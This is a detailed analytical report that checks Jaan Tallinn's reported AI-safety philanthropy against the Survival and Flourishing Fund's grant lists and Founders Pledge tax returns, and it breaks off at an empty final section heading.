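# How Far Jaan Tallinn's Reported Giving Can Be Counted and Checked

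## What Tallinn reports each year and how he counts it

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who co-founded Skype and became a major private funder of work on the risks of advanced AI. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, described him as an early investor in the AI company DeepMind and a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, and the Future of Life Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), his early stake in the AI company Anthropic made him a billionaire.

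In 2020 Tallinn pledged a minimum amount of giving for each year from 2020 to 2024. Every spring from 2021 to 2025 he posted a short account of the previous year's giving on the forum LessWrong, with a link to an itemised list on his site, jaan.info. The dollar totals in those five posts add up to about $144M, though what they include varies slightly from year to year. The sum is based on endpoint grants, which are money that has reached the organisation or person who will use it, as opposed to money placed in a fund that will pass it on.

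### How the money travels

Tallinn makes some gifts directly to the recipient. Many others follow advice from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund". SFF collects applications, organises their evaluation and publishes recommendations. The donors then decide what to fund and pay the recipients.

SFF's main method is the S-Process. Several people SFF calls recommenders estimate the value of each further dollar to each applicant. These estimates generally fall as a grant grows, since the first $100,000 might hire a badly needed researcher and the fifth $100,000 might do much less. The funder adds estimates too, and software turns all of them into proposed amounts. An applicant whose estimates fall quickly can get a smaller grant, so there is no fixed line between passing and failing. The 2025 round had twelve recommenders, with Tallinn as the funder, and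 Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) put the expected payout at $34.92M. These are recommendations, and Tallinn may not make some of the grants if he finds them too awkward or slow to complete, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

Tallinn also gives through channels other than SFF's regular rounds. Speculation Grants are early grants that SFF makes before a round ends and normally deducts from the later recommendation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined that programme, wrote that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit. SFF's Initiative Committee proposes grants outside the regular rounds, such as $300,000 in 2024 for the statistics website Our World in Data. Those grants go through Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that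 develops the S-Process software. In 2023, Tallinn was also the largest funder of Lightspeed Grants, a programme run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong.

### The pledge and the five totals

Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, announced "a concrete commitment for 2020-2024". He tied it to ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain:

minimum giving for a year, in dollars = 20,000 × the lowest price of ETH in that year

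Nobody can know the minimum until the year is over, since the price may still fall. Using the lowest price also makes the promise much easier to meet than "20,000 ETH a year" suggests. The 2024 low was $2,100, which puts that year's promise at $42M. A donor who gave coins when they traded at $3,000 would cover that with 14,000 of them.

*Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* reports $4.3M of endpoint grants, mostly through SFF rounds. Tallinn wrote that this exceeded his minimum "by about 2x". He didn't state the minimum or the ETH price, so the table's 2020 figures for both are calculated back from that remark. He stated both for the later years.

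| Year | Lowest ETH price | Commitment | Reported total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $108 (implied) | about $2.15M (implied) | $4.3M | Endpoint grants; no separate figure for costs |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4M | $22M | Endpoint grants, with $1.9M to organisations that regrant; leaves out one large project |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9M | $23M | Endpoint grants and some administrative costs ($22.9M without them) |
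| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8M | $44M | Endpoint grants, software development and administration ($43.2M without the last two) |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42M | $51M | Endpoint grants only; a further $2.0M went on administration and software |

By his own count, Tallinn exceeded the minimum every year. His smallest margin relative to the commitment was in 2022, when he reported about $3M, or 16%, more than he had pledged. He would have missed the pledge that year only if roughly $3M of the grants he counted did not belong in the total. For 2021 to 2024 together, he committed $100M and reported $140M.

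Tallinn wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that the pledge had ended but he would keep giving. He had already made over $4M of endpoint grants in the first quarter of 2025 and had promised at least $10M to that year's SFF round. When a reader asked whether he had an end-game plan for his giving, he replied, under his forum name Jaan, that he had none and was quite uncertain when advanced AI would arrive.

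The five overviews came out between late April and late May, so one for 2025 would have been due in spring 2026, but none seems to have appeared. The main figures for 2025 and 2026 are therefore the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which don't measure the same thing as the overviews. For instance, SFF expects to distribute $63.64M in its 2026 main round, but part of that money comes from a second funder, Dustin Moskovitz.

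### Comparing 2023 with 2024

Tallinn's last two headline figures measure different things. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2024) lists $44M as the main figure, including software and administration costs, and puts the amount without them in brackets. A year later he led with grants alone, at $51M, and added the costs afterwards. Comparing the two headline figures directly gives a rise of 16%.

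Without costs, the total rose 18%, from $43.2M in 2023 to $51M in 2024. With costs included in both years, it rose 20%, from $44M to $53M. The difference between the two results is small, and rounding accounts for some of it, since "$51M" could mean anything from $50.5M to $51.5M. Costs changed more, from about $0.8M in 2023 to $2.0M in 2024. The 2023 figure comes from subtracting from a rounded total, so it could be as low as $0.3M or as high as $1.3M. Tallinn did not break down the $2.0M or name who received it. SFC would be an obvious candidate for the software part.

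The same choice affects any five-year sum. The headline figures add up to $144.3M. The total is $143.4M without the costs Tallinn disclosed and $146.3M with all of them. He published no cost figure for 2020 or 2021, so neither adjusted total is fully consistent.

Tallinn also changed his wording. For 2020, 2021 and 2022 he wrote that he "made" endpoint grants, and for 2023 and 2024 that his donations "funded" them. "Funded" suits money that passes through an intermediary, as it did with Lightspeed Grants in 2023. He has not explained the change, which may be insignificant.

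### Why he counts endpoints

SFF's beginnings show how endpoint counting avoids counting the same dollar more than once. Tallinn donated to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on existential risk. In 2019 BERI made a grant of about $2M to start SFF. SFF then recommended grants to other organisations from its donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor proposes grants. A dollar on that route goes from Tallinn to BERI, from BERI to SFF's account, and from the account to, say, a research institute. Adding up what Tallinn, BERI and SFF each gave would count that dollar three times, but Tallinn counts it once, when the institute gets it.

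The rule also determines the year in which a gift counts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists recommendations of about $1.8M from its donor-advised fund in the 2019 rounds and about $1.1M in the 2020 rounds. (The total is more than BERI's $2M, so other money must have come in.) Money that Tallinn gave away in 2019 or earlier could therefore become an endpoint grant in 2020, the first year of the pledge. Similarly, Aaronson's $200,000 should count when the charities he picks receive it, not when Tallinn gives him the power to choose.

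The endpoint is harder to identify when the recipient is itself a grantmaker. In its 2024 round, SFF recommended that Tallinn give $530,000 to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and $522,000 to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants. Longview is the endpoint if it spends general support on salaries, but if it passes the money to a laboratory, the laboratory is the endpoint and the grant may belong to a later year. Tallinn did not explain in the 2024 overview how he treats such cases.

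Late payments also make it unclear which year some grants count toward. When Tallinn gave his figure of over $4M for early 2025, he left out "2024 grants that were slow to disburse". He may have counted those grants in the $51M for 2024. If so, that total includes money that had not arrived by the end of the year, contrary to the plain meaning of an endpoint grant. Or he may have left them out of both figures, to count in full-year 2025. A 2025 account would probably have settled the question.

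### Two loose ends from 2021

Tallinn wrote that his $22M total for 2021 included $1.9M for four organisations that regrant: the Long-Term Future Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, Impetus Grants and "PPF" (probably the Players Philanthropy Fund, whose name SFF shortens in the same way). He thought some of that $1.9M probably did not belong in the year's endpoint grants, but he did not work out how much because he was well above his commitment either way. Without any of the $1.9M, the total is $20.1M, still well above his minimum of $14.4M.

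But the $1.9M is hard to reconcile with SFF's list. The two 2021 rounds show $675,000 and $1,417,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund and $699,000 for the EA Infrastructure Fund, all from Tallinn. That is about $2.8M for two of the four organisations. The most likely explanation is that some of the money recommended in the second half of 2021 was paid out in 2022. If so, the doubt about regranting that money applies to 2022, for which Tallinn gave no regranting figure. That year also had the smallest margin relative to the commitment, although it would take about $3M of wrongly counted grants to eliminate it.

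The other unresolved item could be much larger. Tallinn wrote in April 2022 that he had an ongoing "substantial charitable project" which the 2021 numbers did not reflect. He said he might report it retroactively the next year or in 2024, and thought this likely if the ETH price held, because the S-Process alone could not handle such an amount. Later in 2022, ether fell as low as $993.64, around a third of its price when he wrote.

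Tallinn did not mention the project in any of the three later overviews. If he included it in the totals without saying so, 2023 is the obvious year to check, because the reported total nearly doubled that year, from $23M to $44M. A reader of Tallinn's post for 2023 picked out the ten largest donations from the itemised list. The top three were $2.8M to the Cooperative AI Foundation, $1.846M to the Alignment Research Center for its model-evaluation team, and $1.733M for Lightcone Infrastructure. The ten add up to $14.0M, about a third of the year's grants. No single donation is close to large enough to explain the $21M rise, and nothing in the ten descriptions suggests a project from 2021. The total could still include the project as many smaller payments. Tallinn may also have dropped it when ether fell, or paid for it outside the reported totals.

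### Cryptocurrency and shares

The pledge formula uses the price of ether to set a dollar amount, but it does not show that Tallinn gave ether. He could have met the whole commitment in cash, bitcoin or shares.

Tallinn has made some gifts in cryptocurrency. Kahn reported two to Faculty, a London AI company in which Tallinn was already an investor: 350 ETH in January 2018, then worth about $434,000, and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, then worth about $316,000. Tallinn told Kahn that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency, and that selling it first would have meant paying needless capital gains tax and having less to give. Faculty recorded the coins as an intangible asset, so its accounts show falls in their price but not rises. It also sold about $144,000 worth of ether between March 2019 and March 2020. The same gift can therefore have different values on the day it arrives, in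 the recipient's accounts and when the recipient sells it. The bitcoin gift fell in the first pledge year and would make up about 7% of the $4.3M for 2020 if Tallinn counted it, but his overview does not show whether he did.

The value of a gift can change at more points when it goes through a fund. For example, a donor might put 1,000 ETH into a donor-advised fund in year 1, when each coin is worth $2,000. The fund sells the coins in year 2 at $3,000 each. In year 3, it keeps $0.1M for its costs and pays the remaining $2.9M to a charity.

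| Counting rule (hypothetical example) | Total | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Market value when the ether enters the fund | $2.0M | 1 |
| Cash from the sale | $3.0M | 2 |
| Endpoint grant without costs, as in the 2024 headline | $2.9M | 3 |
| Endpoint grant with costs, as in the 2023 headline | $3.0M | 3 |
| Gift to the fund plus grant to the charity | $4.9M | 1 and 3 |

The last rule counts the same money twice. The others are all defensible, but their amounts differ by half and their dates by as much as two years. If the two prices were swapped, the gift would be worth $3.0M on entry and the charity would get $1.9M. Tallinn's definition of an endpoint grant supports counting the $2.9M in year 3, and he doesn't have to value the ether himself here because the charity receives dollars. When the coins go directly to the recipient, as they did with Faculty, somebody has to choose a price, most naturally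 the one on the day of the gift.

Tallinn does not say in any of his five overviews how he values gifts of cryptocurrency or shares, including his Anthropic shares. Shares in a private company are harder to value than cryptocurrency because they have no daily price and the last funding round may be many months old. He has described his general policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, which suggests that he sells the shares first and then grants dollars. If so, his totals would include the gain on the shares only when the money reached recipients, perhaps years after the sale.

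## What the published grant lists show

SFF publishes a cumulative list of the grants it has recommended since 2019 and a separate announcement for each round. The rows under Tallinn's name for 2020 to 2024 add up to $109.1M, about three quarters of the $143.4M he reported for those years, excluding costs. Much of the difference comes from how SFF fills in the list.

### How to read the cumulative list

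Each row gives a round, a source, an organisation, an amount, a receiving charity and a purpose. The source is the funder that SFF expects to provide the money. Where a row has two sources, the amounts follow the order of the names, which changes between rounds. The Future of Life Institute comes first in the second half of 2023, and Tallinn comes first in 2024 and 2026. In that 2023 round, "$252,000 and $1,000" for the Oxford China Policy Lab therefore means that $1,000 came from Tallinn. His part of the round's four shared rows was $251,000, but a reader who took the first figure in each as his would count $1,548,000.

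The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes the rows in its list as grants it has "recommended", and it doesn't mark which ones the funders paid. It also edits the rows later. A recommended grant of $100,000 to the Open Memetics Institute in the 2025 announcement now appears in the list under the name Epistemic Garden.

Speculation Grants cause a less visible problem, because SFF recorded them differently in 2024 and 2025. When one of these early grants is larger than the later recommendation, the recipient keeps the larger amount. For 2024, SFF entered that larger amount. The list shows $480,000 for a lab at the Australian National University, although Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives a recommendation of $32,000. Seven rows of this kind add $0.85M and bring the main round to $19.86M, exactly the amount SFF expected to distribute.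 For 2025, SFF went back to entering recommendations. The list shows $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, although its earlier Speculation Grant was $520,000.

### Tallinn and the other funders

| Co-funder | Rounds | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur | 2020 and 2021 | $0.99M |
| The Casey and Family Foundation | Second half of 2021 | $0.50M |
| Future of Life Institute | Second half of 2023 | $1.55M |
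| Future of Life Institute | FlexHEGs, 2024 | $1.00M |
| Blake Borgeson, a private donor | FlexHEGs, 2024 | $0.40M |
| Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | 2026 | $29.0M |

The co-funders make little difference to the totals before 2026. They account for $4.4M in 2020 to 2024, compared with Tallinn's $109.1M. They matter more in individual rounds, most clearly in the 2024 FlexHEGs round. FlexHEGs ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantees") are mechanisms in AI chips that would let parties to an agreement check each other's compliance without exposing private data.

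Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) gives each funder a separate column. Tallinn's has four entries:

- Amodo Design, $1,094,000
- Earendil, $682,000 for one project and $547,000 for another
- TamperSec, $376,000

Tallinn's grants add up to $2,699,000. The Future of Life Institute gave $1,000,000 to five other recipients, most of it to universities, and Borgeson gave $400,000 in all, adding between $1,000 and $135,000 to every grant. Crediting Tallinn with the whole $4.1M round would overstate his part by about half. Tallinn co-founded the Institute, but SFF treats it as a separate funder, and the Institute's *2024 Grants* confirms that it took part in the round.

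The 2026 main round is different because more of the firm funding comes from Moskovitz than from Tallinn. The rows list $29.0M from Moskovitz, $25.1M from Tallinn, and another $9.0M that Tallinn will pay only if the recipients raise money elsewhere. These total $63.1M, about $0.5M less than the $63.64M SFF expects to distribute. Speculation Grants larger than the recommendations probably explain the difference, as they did in 2024 and 2025.

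### Matching pledges

The conditional money comes from matching pledges, which SFF introduced in 2025 and marks with ‡. The recipient chooses a matching rate between 0.25 and 4 and a deadline:

payment = the smaller of (a) the pledge and (b) the matching rate × outside donations received by the deadline

In 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure got a pledge of up to $500,000, at a rate of $0.25 for each outside dollar it raised. It had to raise $2M to claim the full amount by the March 31, 2026 deadline. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of $3 per outside dollar, so it needed to raise only $90,000 to claim its full $270,000. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the S-Process because the software accounted for the outside money they would have to raise. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $9.71M of the $34.33M it recommended that year was conditional in this way.

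Lightcone's 2026 row reads "$178,000 +$493,000‡ and $3,011,000". Tallinn's firm grant is $178,000, his conditional pledge is $493,000, and Moskovitz's grant is $3,011,000. If Lightcone claims none of the pledge, Tallinn provides about 6% of the money. If it claims all of it, he provides $671,000, or 18%. The row does not include the matching rate, so readers can't calculate how much Lightcone has to raise. It is also unclear whether Moskovitz's grant counts as outside money. This question did not arise in 2025 because Tallinn was the only funder.

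### SFF DAF and SAF in 2020

The 2020 grants listed under Tallinn's name add up to $3.63M. Another $1.08M is listed under "SFF DAF", the donor-advised fund that SFF keeps at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and $218,000 is listed under "SAF".

Tallinn had funded BERI's starting grant to SFF. If SFF paid its 2019 recommendations in full, the rest of that grant would cover only about $0.2M of the 2020 DAF rows. The other $0.9M or so could have been new gifts from Tallinn, other donors' money or investment gains.

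SAF (Survival and Flourishing) was a project of the charity Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs. The funding notice *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* describes SAF as having overlapping leadership with SFF but no formal relationship to it. SAF generally handled grants that SFF did not, and Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) directed individuals without a sponsoring charity to SAF. The only SAF row is for a programme at the University of Oxford. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists SFF as the source of that grant, so SAF may have taken over the payment later. Neither the notice nor the application form identifies SAF's donors.

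| What counts as Tallinn's in 2020 | Total |
|---|---|
| His named rows only | $3.63M |
| Plus SFF DAF | $4.71M |
| Plus SFF DAF and SAF | $4.93M |
| His own reported total | $4.3M |

Adding only the DAF grants from the first half of the year gives $4.28M, which would round to his figure. That could easily be a coincidence, since his named rows plus about $0.7M of gifts made outside SFF would explain the total just as well. The full DAF amount fits less easily, because it would bring his total above $4.3M before counting any direct gifts. He met his pledge for the year under any of these readings, provided he paid most of what SFF recommended.

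### The second round of 2023

The list is least reliable for the second half of 2023. SFF's page for that round, Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), puts the expected total at $21.29M:

- $9.62M recommended by Lightspeed Grants
- $9.16M recommended by SFF, with $7.61M from Tallinn and $1.55M from the Future of Life Institute
- $2.51M in earlier grants, above what the two programmes later recommended

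Tallinn asked SFF to include the Lightspeed grants in its announcement. The column headed "Jaan Tallinn via LSG" in SFF's table adds up to the entire $9.62M. But SFF's accompanying text describes Tallinn as the largest Lightspeed funder, which implies that there were others, and it does not name them or give their amounts. SFF lists the charity and purpose for most of the Lightspeed recipients as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement", so it evidently expected Lightspeed to publish the details. Until the other funders' shares are known, $9.62M is an upper limit on Tallinn's part.

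Lightspeed split its grants into two payments, which SFF calls tranches, and SFF left the first payments out of its cumulative list. For Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, the round page lists a first Lightspeed payment of $195,500, a second of $206,127 and $164,000 from SFF, for a total of $565,627. The cumulative list shows $370,000, which is about the sum of the second Lightspeed payment and the SFF amount.

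Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group, is a more extreme case. Lightspeed recommended $493,000, split into a first payment of $438,000 and a second of $55,000. Orthogonal had also received a $275,000 Speculation Grant, which replaced the second payment under SFF's footnotes, so it should have received $438,000 + $275,000 = $713,000. The list shows only the replaced second payment of $55,000.

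| Recipient | Tallinn's amount in the cumulative list | Amount meant to be paid, from the round page |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | $370,000 | $565,627 |
| Orthogonal | $55,000 | $713,000 |
| MIT (Tegmark group) | $223,000 | $1,000,000 |
| SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars | $345,000 | $885,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $60,000 | $803,500 |

The right-hand column treats all Lightspeed money as Tallinn's. Tallinn gave the physicist Max Tegmark's group at MIT $1,000,000 on his own initiative before the round ended. The S-Process later produced a recommendation of $223,000, which SFF included in the list even though the earlier grant replaced it. For the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the list shows $769,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $60,000 from Tallinn, but his share was slightly larger than the Institute's when his Speculation Grant and the first Lightspeed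 payment are included.

This reading of the footnotes can be checked against a total that SFF reports. Applying the same rules to every row produces eight recipients whose earlier grants exceeded the later recommendations. The excess ranges from about $13,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab to $777,000 for MIT and adds up to $2.51M, which matches SFF's total. The larger amounts in the table are therefore very likely what SFF intended, but they don't prove that the money was paid.

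| Tallinn's part of the round | Amount | In the cumulative list? |
|---|---|---|
| SFF recommendations | $7.61M | Yes |
| Second Lightspeed payments, recipients in the list | $2.00M | Yes |
| Second Lightspeed payments, other recipients | $1.96M | No |
| First Lightspeed payments | $5.67M | No |
| Earlier grants above the recommendations | $2.51M | No |
| Total | $19.75M | $9.61M of it |

The list therefore includes less than half of what Tallinn may have provided in this round. Many individual researchers are missing from it because Lightspeed was their only source of funding.

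### List totals and reported totals

| Year | Tallinn's rows in SFF's list | Endpoint grants he reported, without known costs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3.6M | $4.3M | $0.7M |
| 2021 | $18.4M | $22M | $3.6M |
| 2022 | $18.2M | $22.9M | $4.7M |
| 2023 | $29.7M | $43.2M | $13.5M |
| 2024 | $39.2M | $51M | $11.8M |

Tallinn's own total is higher than the SFF recommendations in every year, as expected of a donor who also gives outside SFF. His totals would be less believable if the recommendations exceeded them.

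Most of the 2023 difference can be explained. Adding the $10.1M missing from the second-half round raises the list total to $39.8M and leaves a difference of $3.4M. SFF's list also omits Tallinn's largest donation that year, $2.8M to the Cooperative AI Foundation, and including it reduces the difference to $0.6M. The match is encouraging, but it holds only if all the Lightspeed money was Tallinn's and he paid everything in 2023. Payments from the second-half round could easily have run into 2024.

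The 2024 figure combines $19.86M from the main round, $2.70M from FlexHEGs and $16.61M from the Initiative Committee. The committee's 28 rows include $4M for the Montreal AI institute Mila and $1M for the Signal Foundation. Two identical rows each list $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros, through the Center for Applied Rationality, for "General support of flexHEG prototyping". They could be two instalments or the same grant entered twice. Seven other rows separate them, which makes an accidental copy a little less likely, and other recipients also have more than one committee grant that year. A third row lists $200,000 for Lightcone through the same charity for the same purpose, and may even be the two Lagerros grants combined. A duplicate Lagerros row would add only 0.3% to the year's list total but would double the apparent funding for Lagerros.

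SFF already used the larger amounts for the 2024 main round, so correcting for Speculation Grants does not reduce that year's $11.8M difference. Late payments from 2023 could reduce it, but they would widen the 2023 gap by the same amount. They would not change the two-year totals, which are $79.0M on the corrected list and $94.2M in Tallinn's reports. Subtracting the Cooperative AI Foundation's $2.8M from the difference leaves about $12.4M missing from SFF's list, unless a lot of money from 2022 rounds arrived in 2023.

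Direct gifts probably make up much of that. SFF's rules also allow for grants that never enter the list. In the second round of 2020, any recommender could veto the public endorsement of a grant, and Tallinn could still make the grant. The list has Initiative Committee rows for 2024 only, so any grants the committee proposed in other years would be missing too. The list also doesn't include a newer commitment. SFF announced that Tallinn would put at least $5M towards a prize for safety inspections between AI companies, with up to $5M more in matching money.

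A close match between annual totals does not confirm the individual grants. SFF's 2023 list shows $3,247,000 for the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, $1.4M more than the $1,846,000 in Tallinn's itemised list. For the Cooperative AI Foundation, SFF's figure is $2.8M lower than Tallinn's. These differences add up to $4.2M, but they partly cancel out, so the annual totals differ by only $1.4M. Both lists show $1,733,000 for Lightcone that year.

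## What tax filings and recipients can confirm

US tax returns are a useful check on Tallinn's overviews and SFF's list because the charities that pay and receive the grants file the returns independently. The returns support many of the amounts he reported, but they seldom identify him as the donor.

### What the returns disclose

US public charities file Form 990, and private foundations file Form 990-PF. Anyone can inspect either form, and both list the filer's larger grants by recipient and amount. Filers generally name donors of $5,000 or more on an attachment called Schedule B. Public charities may remove those names from the public copy, but private foundations must leave them in.

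Most of the US organisations Tallinn funds are public charities. Their public returns show total contributions but don't name donors, so they are a weak test of what he gave. If an institute says Tallinn gave it $1M in a certain year but its return shows total contributions of $400,000, something is wrong. A total of $6M is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it. The payer's return is more useful because it names the recipient and gives an amount. When the payer is an intermediary, though, its list of grants doesn't show whose money it passed on.

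### Founders Pledge

Founders Pledge Inc is the most useful filer for checking Tallinn's giving. It is a New York charity that encourages entrepreneurs to donate and passes their money on. According to ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc*, it filed Form 990-PF through 2023 and Form 990 for 2024, when it reported operating a donor-advised fund.

Several websites republish Founders Pledge Inc's grant lists, and some get the year wrong. GrantExec's *Founders Pledge Inc* assigns 76 grants worth $33,029,496 to 2024, while Intellispect's *Founders Pledge Inc* gives the same count and total for the year ending December 2023. ProPublica's asset figures support the 2023 date. Kindora's *Founders Pledge* dates the 2024 grants to 2025, but Grantable's *Founders Pledge Inc* correctly puts the largest of them in 2024. The wrong dates would make Tallinn's grants seem to routinely arrive a year late.

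Eight of the ten largest donations on Tallinn's 2023 list have a corresponding entry in the Founders Pledge tax return for that year. These eight account for $9.9M of the $14.0M.

| Recipient | Tallinn's 2023 list | SFF recommendation | Founders Pledge, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $2,800,000 | None | No grant this large |
| Alignment Research Center, evaluation team | $1,846,000 | $3,247,000 | $1,846,000 |
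| Lightcone, through the Center for Applied Rationality | $1,733,000 | $1,733,000 | $1.92M, shared with another project |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,327,000 | $1,327,000 | Not among the largest grants |
| Manifold Markets | $1,241,000 | $1,241,000 | $1.24M |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | $1,159,000 | $1,159,000, plus $427,000 in 2022 | $1,586,000 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $1,000,000 | None | $1.00M |
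| MIT (Tegmark group) | $1,000,000 | $223,000 | $1.10M, including general support |
| Meridian Prime | $1,000,000 | None | $1.00M |
| Center for AI Safety | $909,000 | $909,000 | $909,000 |

Another payer must have handled the grants to the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Neither is on GrantExec's list of the 20 largest 2023 grants, which range from $2.54M to $565,000.

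The matches for Carnegie Mellon and Meridian Prime are especially informative because neither grant is in SFF's public list of recommendations. For grants that are in the list, other donors could have followed SFF's recommendations through Founders Pledge, producing matching amounts without any of Tallinn's money. The purpose of the Carnegie Mellon grant also matches, since both Tallinn's list and the return name the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab.

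Some smaller grants also match SFF's list. The Unjournal, which organises reviews of research, is listed at $565,000 in both. Founders Pledge also paid $1.097M to the Centre for Effective Altruism's US charity for the Long-Term Future Fund and three of the Centre's teams. SFF's recommendations for those four in the second half of 2023 add up to exactly that amount ($692,000, $166,000, $126,000 and $113,000).

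### ARC Evals and the first round of 2023

The largest discrepancy in the table is for ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became the independent organisation METR. The tax return and Tallinn's own list both show $1,846,000, so the team almost certainly received that amount in that payment. SFF recommended $1,401,000 more, and its list doesn't explain why.

A single 2023 payment of $1,401,000 would have been Tallinn's fourth-largest donation that year, but no such payment is in the top ten. He may have paid it in smaller amounts, in another year, or not at all. Founders Pledge does not seem to have paid it late, because the $184,000 for METR in the 2024 return matches what METR was due from SFF's 2024 round.

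Two other recipients in the same round show a similar gap. SFF recommended $1,098,000 for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Founders Pledge paid $598,000. The difference of exactly $500,000 looks like an earlier grant that SFF deducted. For FAR AI, another research organisation, SFF lists grants of $2,028,000 and $1,063,000, while the return shows about $1.15M in total. All three recommendations were large enough for Tallinn's top ten, but none is in it.

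SFF recommended a total of $7.44M for ARC Evals, Redwood and FAR AI in that round, and Founders Pledge paid them about $3.6M in 2023. The $3.8M difference makes the close match between the 2023 totals, which left only $0.6M unexplained, less convincing. If none of that $3.8M reached the recipients in 2023, the unexplained amount rises to $4.4M.

### Late payments

The return for ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, suggests that the money SFF recommended for it in 2022 did not arrive until 2023. SFF recommended $427,000 in the second half of 2022 and $1,159,000 in the first half of 2023. Together these exactly equal the $1,586,000 that Founders Pledge reported for 2023. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* included the warning about slow grants that SFF repeated in 2025.

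There may be a second case from the same round. Founders Pledge paid about $1.05M to the Players Philanthropy Fund, which receives money for projects without their own charity. The return names four projects, and SFF had recommended grants for three of them:

- Arkose, $683,000
- Project Solve, $196,000
- Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs, $170,000, from the second half of 2022

The three add up to $1,049,000. That leaves at most about $6,000 for the fourth project, Spiro, so this match could be a coincidence.

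The timing matters because Tallinn exceeded his 2022 pledge by only about $3M. If he counted both of these grants in 2022 but they arrived in 2023, the margin would fall by about $0.6M. A much larger grant from that round seems to have arrived in 2022. Kindora lists $2.179M from Founders Pledge to the Alignment Research Center, the exact amount SFF recommended in the second half of 2022. The payment does not appear among the 2023 or 2024 grants, so it almost certainly belongs to the 2022 return. If it had arrived in 2023, the margin for 2022 would have been less than $1M.

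### Testing the 2024 return

The purposes listed in the 2023 return name teams and projects, which helped with the matching. The 2024 entries published by Kindora all list the same purpose, "fund charitable activities", so the comparison depends on the amounts. The amounts are easier to compare after deducting the Speculation Grants that recipients had already received.

| Recipient | SFF recommendation, 2024 | Speculation Grant | Remainder | Founders Pledge, 2024 |
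|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $50,000 | $1,096,000 | $1,096,000 |
| MATS Research | $639,000 | $55,000 | $584,000 | $584,000 |
| Safe AI Forum | $580,000 | $40,000 | $540,000 | $540,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $518,000 | $25,000 | $493,000 | $493,000 |
| METR | $204,000 | $20,000 | $184,000 | $184,000 |
| Alignment Research Center | $197,000 | $50,000 | $147,000 | $147,000 |
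| Topos Institute | $213,000 | $120,000 | $93,000 | $93,000 |
| AI Objectives Institute | $538,000 | $10,000 | $528,000 | $538,000 |
| FAR AI | $383,000 | $20,000 | $363,000 | $367,304 |

The first seven match exactly, as do three others outside the table. The method also works for charities that receive money for several projects. Rethink Priorities was due $74,000 for itself, $241,000 for Apollo Research, $153,000 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and $52,000 for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. These add up to $520,000, the amount in the return. Adding up the amounts in the same way also gives exact matches for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Hack Foundation, and Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs.

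Two more amounts match SFF's lists after an extra step. Palisade Research was due $356,000 from the 2024 round but received $726,000. The $370,000 difference equals its entry in SFF's list for the second half of 2023, which suggests another late payment. Ashgro, a charity that receives money for AI safety projects, got $741,500. That equals the $690,000 due to three of its projects plus $51,500, half of a $103,000 grant it shared with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SFF did not state how the two charities would split that 2024 grant, but it divided a 2025 grant for the same researcher equally between them.

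The AI Objectives Institute is an exception, because Founders Pledge paid it the full recommendation without deducting the earlier $10,000. Brown University, the Basis Research Institute and the University of Rhode Island's foundation also received their full recommendations. For all four, most or all of the recommended amount came from the round's Fairness Track, a separate group of recommenders, so SFF may have handled their early grants differently.

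In a few other cases, Founders Pledge paid more than the remainder. The excess was $4,304 for FAR AI, about $10,000 for SecureBio and $50,000 for Longview Philanthropy. The extra money could easily have come from other donors, since the return combines everything Founders Pledge gave a recipient.

The amounts for 20 recipients match SFF's recommendations, with or without the deduction. They received $8.2M, all of which relates to the 2024 round except Palisade's $370,000. That is about two fifths of the $19.86M SFF expected to distribute in the main round. So many exact matches can't be a coincidence, but one match on its own could be. Founders Pledge gave the RAND Corporation $1,000,000 in 2024, the same amount as SFF's firm recommendation for a RAND centre. That recommendation came from the 2025 round, so the earlier payment probably had nothing to do with Tallinn.

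### Whether the money was Tallinn's

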